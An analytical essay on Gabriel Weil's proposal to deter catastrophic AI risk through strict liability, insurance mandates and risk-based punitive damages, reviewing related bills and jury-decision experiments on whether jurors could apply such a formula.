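Insurers may not be ready to provide the coverage Weil would require. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), news broke in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. If insurers refuse to cover frontier developers, Weil's requirement would amount to a ban. He might accept that for a system nobody can show to be safe, but insurers may also refuse because they lack the data to set a price.

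Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The fee would be due before any accident, so it wouldn't depend on near misses.

### The legal changes it needs

Weil's scheme requires strict liability. Under negligence law, an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. Courts don't count not building the system as a reasonable precaution. They could impose strict liability by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Weil considers this a modest step within existing law, but thinks courts are unlikely to take it unless someone persuades them that AI is that dangerous.

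Punitive damages require a bigger change, because courts would have to stop requiring malice or recklessness, and Weil sees no way for them to do so only for AI. He told Filan not to expect this change, since courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called "much more prestigious people" than himself. Courts would also need to take a broad view of which accidents a developer could have foreseen, because the exact way an AI system goes wrong will usually be a surprise.

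Weil also writes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that did not materialize. *TXO* is closer to a precedent than this suggests, but later decisions limited it to potential harm to the plaintiff, and almost all of N is potential harm to other people.

For these reasons, Weil thinks the punitive damages he wants are more likely to come from legislation. A statute can remove the recklessness threshold, require insurance and give developers notice of the rules before the first accident. He suggests that this notice might also satisfy the Due Process Clause. It would help answer the objection that a defendant could not have foreseen such a penalty, but it would not remove the obstacle in *Williams*, and an award of 800 times the compensatory damages would still far exceed a single-digit ratio.

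Weil acknowledged to Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but said his plan could look moderate if they were already considering a ban on advanced AI.

### Bills and later statements

In January 2025, three Rhode Island representatives took up the strict liability part of the plan by introducing H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). The bill would make developers of very large models strictly liable when a model injures someone other than its user through conduct that would be a tort or crime if a person did it. Developers could avoid liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. In a release from the Rhode Island General Assembly, Weil called the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". The bill does not include punitive damages for uninsurable risk or an insurance requirement. A Senate committee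 held the companion bill for further study that March.

Rhode Island legislators considered another strict liability bill, H 8052, in 2026. Gilrein (2026) opposed it on behalf of TechNet, a technology trade group, arguing that companies would have no incentive to invest in safety if they were liable however careful they had been. The economics of this argument are wrong, because a strictly liable company still saves money whenever it prevents an accident for less than the accident would cost.

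The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would go further by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. But they would pay only after a catastrophe, so the bill leaves the gap that Weil's formula is supposed to fill.

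Other legislators have proposed limiting liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

Interest in liability grew in Washington in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A week later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the Trump administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

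Weil has kept the main parts of his plan. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which he would propose strict liability, insurance requirements that scale with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. On October 30, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

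## Whether jurors would apply a risk-based formula

Weil's formula works only if a developer that takes less risk can expect to pay less. The closest experiments tested the Polinsky-Shavell multiplier, which also requires jurors to base punitive damages on a probability.

### Awards that ignored the odds

In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) asked 699 people in Phoenix to set punitive damages in three cases. A child had swallowed pills from a bottle whose "childproof" cap didn't meet federal rules, a surgeon had botched an operation on a broken leg, and a car's steering had failed. Each victim had already won $200,000 in compensatory damages, and each company made about $150 million a year. The researchers varied only the share of such victims who ever receive compensation.

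| Chance that the company has to pay | Typical punitive award | Award under the Polinsky-Shavell formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $893,769 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $973,268 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,069 | $800,000 |

(The typical awards are geometric means, which give less weight to a few enormous awards than ordinary averages do.)

Under the formula, damages in the top row should be about 25 times those in the bottom row. The jurors' awards were slightly lower in the top row, though the difference was not statistically significant. The probability was hard to miss, since it was the only number that differed between versions. But the instructions never explained why a low chance of liability calls for higher damages, so the result shows only what people do without that explanation.

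In the second experiment, 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, who learn deterrence theory in their first year, evaluated two decisions based on that theory. In one, a jury had awarded a construction worker $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages for his employer's "grotesquely reckless" safety practices. The judge removed the punitive damages because the worker had been certain to sue and recover. About 84 per cent of the students disagreed with the judge. In the other, the tax authorities would set higher penalties in Utah than in California because they had fewer agents in Utah, and 75 per cent of the students disagreed.

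These answers are weaker evidence than the Phoenix awards. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, points out that the students could only keep or abolish the employer's punishment, and the employer plainly deserved some. The tax question also involved treating people in two states differently, which may have seemed unfair whatever the reason. Schkade and colleagues acknowledged that they had not asked whether a judge may raise an award because the wrongdoing is hard to detect, which would have been closer to what Weil wants.

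In earlier work by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov on vaccines and birth control pills, most people chose the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to withdraw the product and leave less safe ones on the market. A group of judges did the same.

### Giving jurors the arithmetic

Jurors might do better if given the formula. *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (Viscusi, 2001) reports an experiment with 353 people that used model jury instructions written by Polinsky and Shavell. The instructions explained deterrence and included a table that converted the chance of escaping liability into a multiplier. Jurors had to multiply the compensatory damages by that number, choose a separate amount for punishment, and set the final award between the two.

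Feigenson reports that 7 per cent of the jurors gave no deterrence amount and 78 per cent gave a wrong one, so 15 per cent got it right. When the chance of liability was 1 per cent, the table gave a multiplier of 99, but the jurors' figures implied one of less than 2. Many based their answers on the amount the plaintiff's lawyer had requested or on a news report of a similar award. The punishment amount influenced their final awards more than the deterrence amount did.

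Feigenson blames the instructions, which were several hundred words of unfamiliar reasoning, and thinks a simpler version might have worked. Diamond and Casper's *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* offers some support for this, since its mock jurors in a price-fixing case were more likely to follow instructions that came with an explanation. But Viscusi's jurors only had to find a multiplier in a table and multiply once. A jury applying Weil's formula would have to estimate the uninsurable risk, the expected compensable harm and two elasticities before it could start the arithmetic.

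### Small chances of enormous losses

The hardest of those estimates is the risk of catastrophe, and jurors have trouble with small chances of very large losses. In another of Viscusi's experiments, an airline declined to spend $2,000 to repair a cargo door. The chance of an accident ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, and the loss rose from $15,000 to $1.5 billion, so the expected loss was always $1,500. Because the repair cost more than that, the airline was not even negligent by the economic test, but 84 per cent of people awarded punitive damages.

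Feigenson objects that a juror could reasonably want an airline to spend an extra $500 when lives are at stake. The figures fit that explanation, since 74 to 78 per cent of people awarded punitive damages when only property was at risk, and 95 or 96 per cent did when the accident killed 29 or 290 people. The experiment therefore can't separate a poor grasp of probability from a strong concern for human life.

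A test of how people treat harm that did not happen is more worrying for Weil. Viscusi described a company that had caused $10 million in losses but had been lucky, because there had been a 90 per cent chance of much greater losses, perhaps as high as $100 million. Many people based their awards on the worst case. Weil's formula requires jurors to discount harm that did not happen by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as $80 billion instead of $80 quadrillion. Jurors who start from the worst case and adjust too little would set awards far too high.

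Hindsight could also push awards up. Reid Hastie and his co-authors asked one group whether a railroad should be allowed to carry toxic herbicides over a hazardous stretch of track, and a third said no. They told another group that an accident had already happened, and two-thirds of that group awarded punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes the case against juries that Hastie and Viscusi built on such results. Feigenson notes that the information given to the two groups also differed in other ways, but he still thinks jurors are prone to hindsight bias because many other studies have found it. Weil wants jurors to estimate the risk as it looked before deployment, but they would be doing so after an accident.

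### Punishing companies that weighed the risk

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi asked almost 500 people about a car company that knew an electrical defect was causing ten burn deaths a year. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save and decided against the repair. The median punitive award was ten times higher when the company had done this analysis. The geometric mean was only one and a half times higher, and Feigenson notes that this difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

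The median award was nearly three times higher against a company that valued each life at $4 million, as a government agency might, than against one that used $800,000. Jurors apparently used the larger figure as an anchor. They did not punish a company more for refusing a repair that would have cost $1 million per life saved than for refusing one that would have cost $4 million, although the first refusal is much worse on economic grounds.

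Viscusi sees the same reaction in real trials. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to the passengers of a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Both awards are the juries' figures, before any review by a judge. Two famous cases are too few to show how often juries react this way.

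Weil's plan depends on AI developers doing this kind of analysis. If a developer documents a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and releases its system anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer would want to read that document to the jury. A more careless developer may have no such document. Its ignorance would be no excuse under Weil's plan, but might still make jurors less angry.

### Whether these judgments are mistakes

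Sunstein argued in *Moral Heuristics* (2005) that people settle moral questions with simple rules that usually work but sometimes fail. Rachlinski's *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* (2008) illustrates this with the rule against knowingly causing a death. The rule is a good one, but a company that does a cost-benefit analysis puts the expected deaths in writing, so it looks callous even if it was trying to keep deaths as low as possible. Sunstein calls this the "cold-heart heuristic".

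He also argues that moral intuitions are no more likely to be coherent than intuitions about probability, so philosophers should not build theories on them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that intuitions about probability can be checked against an independent standard. Many people say that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no similar proof that the purpose of punishment is deterrence.

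Feigenson argues, against Viscusi and his co-authors, that punitive damages serve retribution as well as deterrence, and that jurors decide them partly so that they can apply their own values. Jurors who condemn a company when asked to do so have therefore not failed at deterrence. Even so, Feigenson finds it hard to justify punishing companies for having studied a risk.

He is right that most of these results don't show jurors doing their present job badly. But Weil's formula has no term for blame, so a jury that bases damages on blame instead will set the wrong incentives, even if its judgment is morally sound.

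### Weil's defense of noisy juries

When Filan suggested that juries might just do what felt right, Weil replied that they don't need to be accurate, as long as they aren't "systematically biased in one direction or the other" and come up with a number that roughly "tracks the risk". A developer responds to what it expects to pay, so errors that cancel out do little harm. Weil also expects each side to call experts on the risk.

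Unpredictable awards can still create the right incentive if their average matches the formula's result. If the formula gives $800 million and juries are equally likely to award $400 million or $1.2 billion, a company that can afford either has the same incentive as if it were certain to pay $800 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept this in principle, but they expect the risk of a huge award to make cautious managers spend too much on avoiding it.

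The experiments give more reason to doubt that awards would track the risk. Suppose two developers' systems injure patients in the same way. One system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and the other had a one-in-ten-million chance. For a $1 million injury, the formula asks for $800 million from the first developer and $80 million from the second. If the two juries are equally outraged, they might award $440 million in each case:

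| | Formula | Award based on equal outrage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier developer | $800 million | $440 million | $360 million too low |
| Safer developer | $80 million | $440 million | $360 million too high |

The errors cancel out, so these juries are unbiased on average. But a developer that spends money to move from the first row to the second saves nothing on the award, when it should save $720 million. It still benefits from fewer accidents that lead to lawsuits, but a superficial fix that leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged would benefit it just as much.

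Jurors would probably be angrier at a developer that ignored its own safety team than at one that listened, and the first developer's system is probably more dangerous, so outrage may sometimes track risk. Expert testimony may also help jurors apply the formula. Diamond and Casper found that complex testimony neither overpowered their mock jurors nor led them to dismiss the expert. But each jury sees only one of the two developers, and chances of one in a million and one in ten million both sound remote.

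Outrage is also a poor guide to damages when a careful developer builds a dangerous system. If the developer took every known precaution and the chance of extinction was still one in a million, the formula would set punitive damages at $800 million. A jury that sees nobody to blame may award none. Jurors who punish according to outrage would bring back the question of fault that strict liability is meant to remove.

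Skewed awards cause a separate problem, even if their average is right. Suppose nine juries in ten award $100 million and the tenth awards $7.1 billion. The average is $800 million. If the developer can pay at most $1 billion, its average payment is only $190 million, and a judge might well reduce the largest award further. Real awards of this size look erratic. Hersch and Viscusi's *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95 per cent of them made by juries. The jury awards were not significantly correlated with compensatory damages, which best predict punitive damages in more ordinary cases.

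Trout objects that the punitive damages Weil proposes would give developers a noisy signal. A developer that sees one jury award $100 million and another $7.1 billion for the same conduct learns little about how much an additional precaution is worth.

None of the experiments described here involved an AI system or a risk of human extinction. Jurors might take such a risk more seriously than the risk from a faulty car, or they might dismiss it as science fiction.

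### Changing what the jury decides

Several redesigns would take some of the work away from jurors, but they fix different problems:

| Redesign | Would awards be steadier? | Would lower risk mean a lower award? |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors rate punishment and a formula converts the rating into dollars | Yes | Only if outrage is lower too |
| Jurors estimate the formula's inputs | Only if their risk estimates are steady | Yes, if they can estimate risk |
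| Jurors complete Hanson's checklist | Mostly | Only if an item on the list changes |
| A judge sets the award | Probably | More reliably than with jurors |
| An agency sets the award | Probably | Yes, if it can estimate risk |

Converted ratings address the dollar scale, which was the main source of erratic awards in the 1998 experiment. Two equally outraged juries would impose nearly the same amount. In the example of the two developers, this makes the problem worse in one way, because both would now reliably pay the same.

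Under the second option, a statute would contain the formula, jurors would estimate its inputs, and a court would do the arithmetic. Weil told Filan that this would be "great" but that nobody yet has a formula whose inputs are easy enough to estimate. Jurors would no longer have to do the multiplication that most of Viscusi's jurors failed at, and they would have no separate step at which to add money for outrage. However, they would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and most people are no better at judging the difference between one in a million and one in ten million than at choosing the right number of dollars. If two estimates of that chance differ tenfold, the resulting awards do too. Jurors who know how the formula works could also choose a probability that produces the award they want.

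The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed checklist to limit the discretion of judges and juries. As Filan and Weil describe it, a court would count the warning signs on a list that applied to the AI system, and punitive damages would grow exponentially with the count. If each item tripled the damages, for example, five items would multiply them by 243. Jurors can answer yes-or-no questions more consistently than they can name a sum of money, but Weil doubts that the questions would stay so simple. A system might be "sorta kinda self-improving", and the jury's answer on that one item would determine whether the award tripled. He also calls the formula arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight. A developer that made its system ten times safer without changing which items applied would pay the same as before.

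Filan suggested a compromise in which experts would spend a year designing a simple checklist to approximate Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea but thought judges were unlikely to impose such a formula on juries on their own, although an expert witness could present it and a legislature could make it binding. Completing such a checklist seems the most promising role for a jury, provided the items are facts about what the developer did and what its tests showed. The experts who wrote the list would already have done the hard work of connecting those facts to the risk.

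Judges are better than jurors at some of these tasks. In the cargo-door experiment, about 30 per cent of roughly 90 judges awarded punitive damages, compared with 84 per cent of the jurors. But 69 per cent of the judges awarded them in the version most like an AI catastrophe, with 290 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. The jurors answered without deliberating, and the severity shift suggests that deliberation would widen the gap between jurors and judges in dollar awards.

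Schkade and colleagues favor moving decisions to agencies if the government wants optimal deterrence, because administrators would pursue that goal even if the public disagreed. An agency could also use the same estimates of risk in every case, which no single jury can do. It would face the public resistance that the Chicago students showed and would still need a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

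An agency with a good estimate of a system's risk before deployment could simply charge the developer a fee then, as Trout proposes. Weil told Filan that a tax might work well if regulators could judge the risk that early, but he doesn't think they can. He expects an accident to reveal more about how dangerous the system was, and an agency that set punitive damages afterwards could use that evidence.
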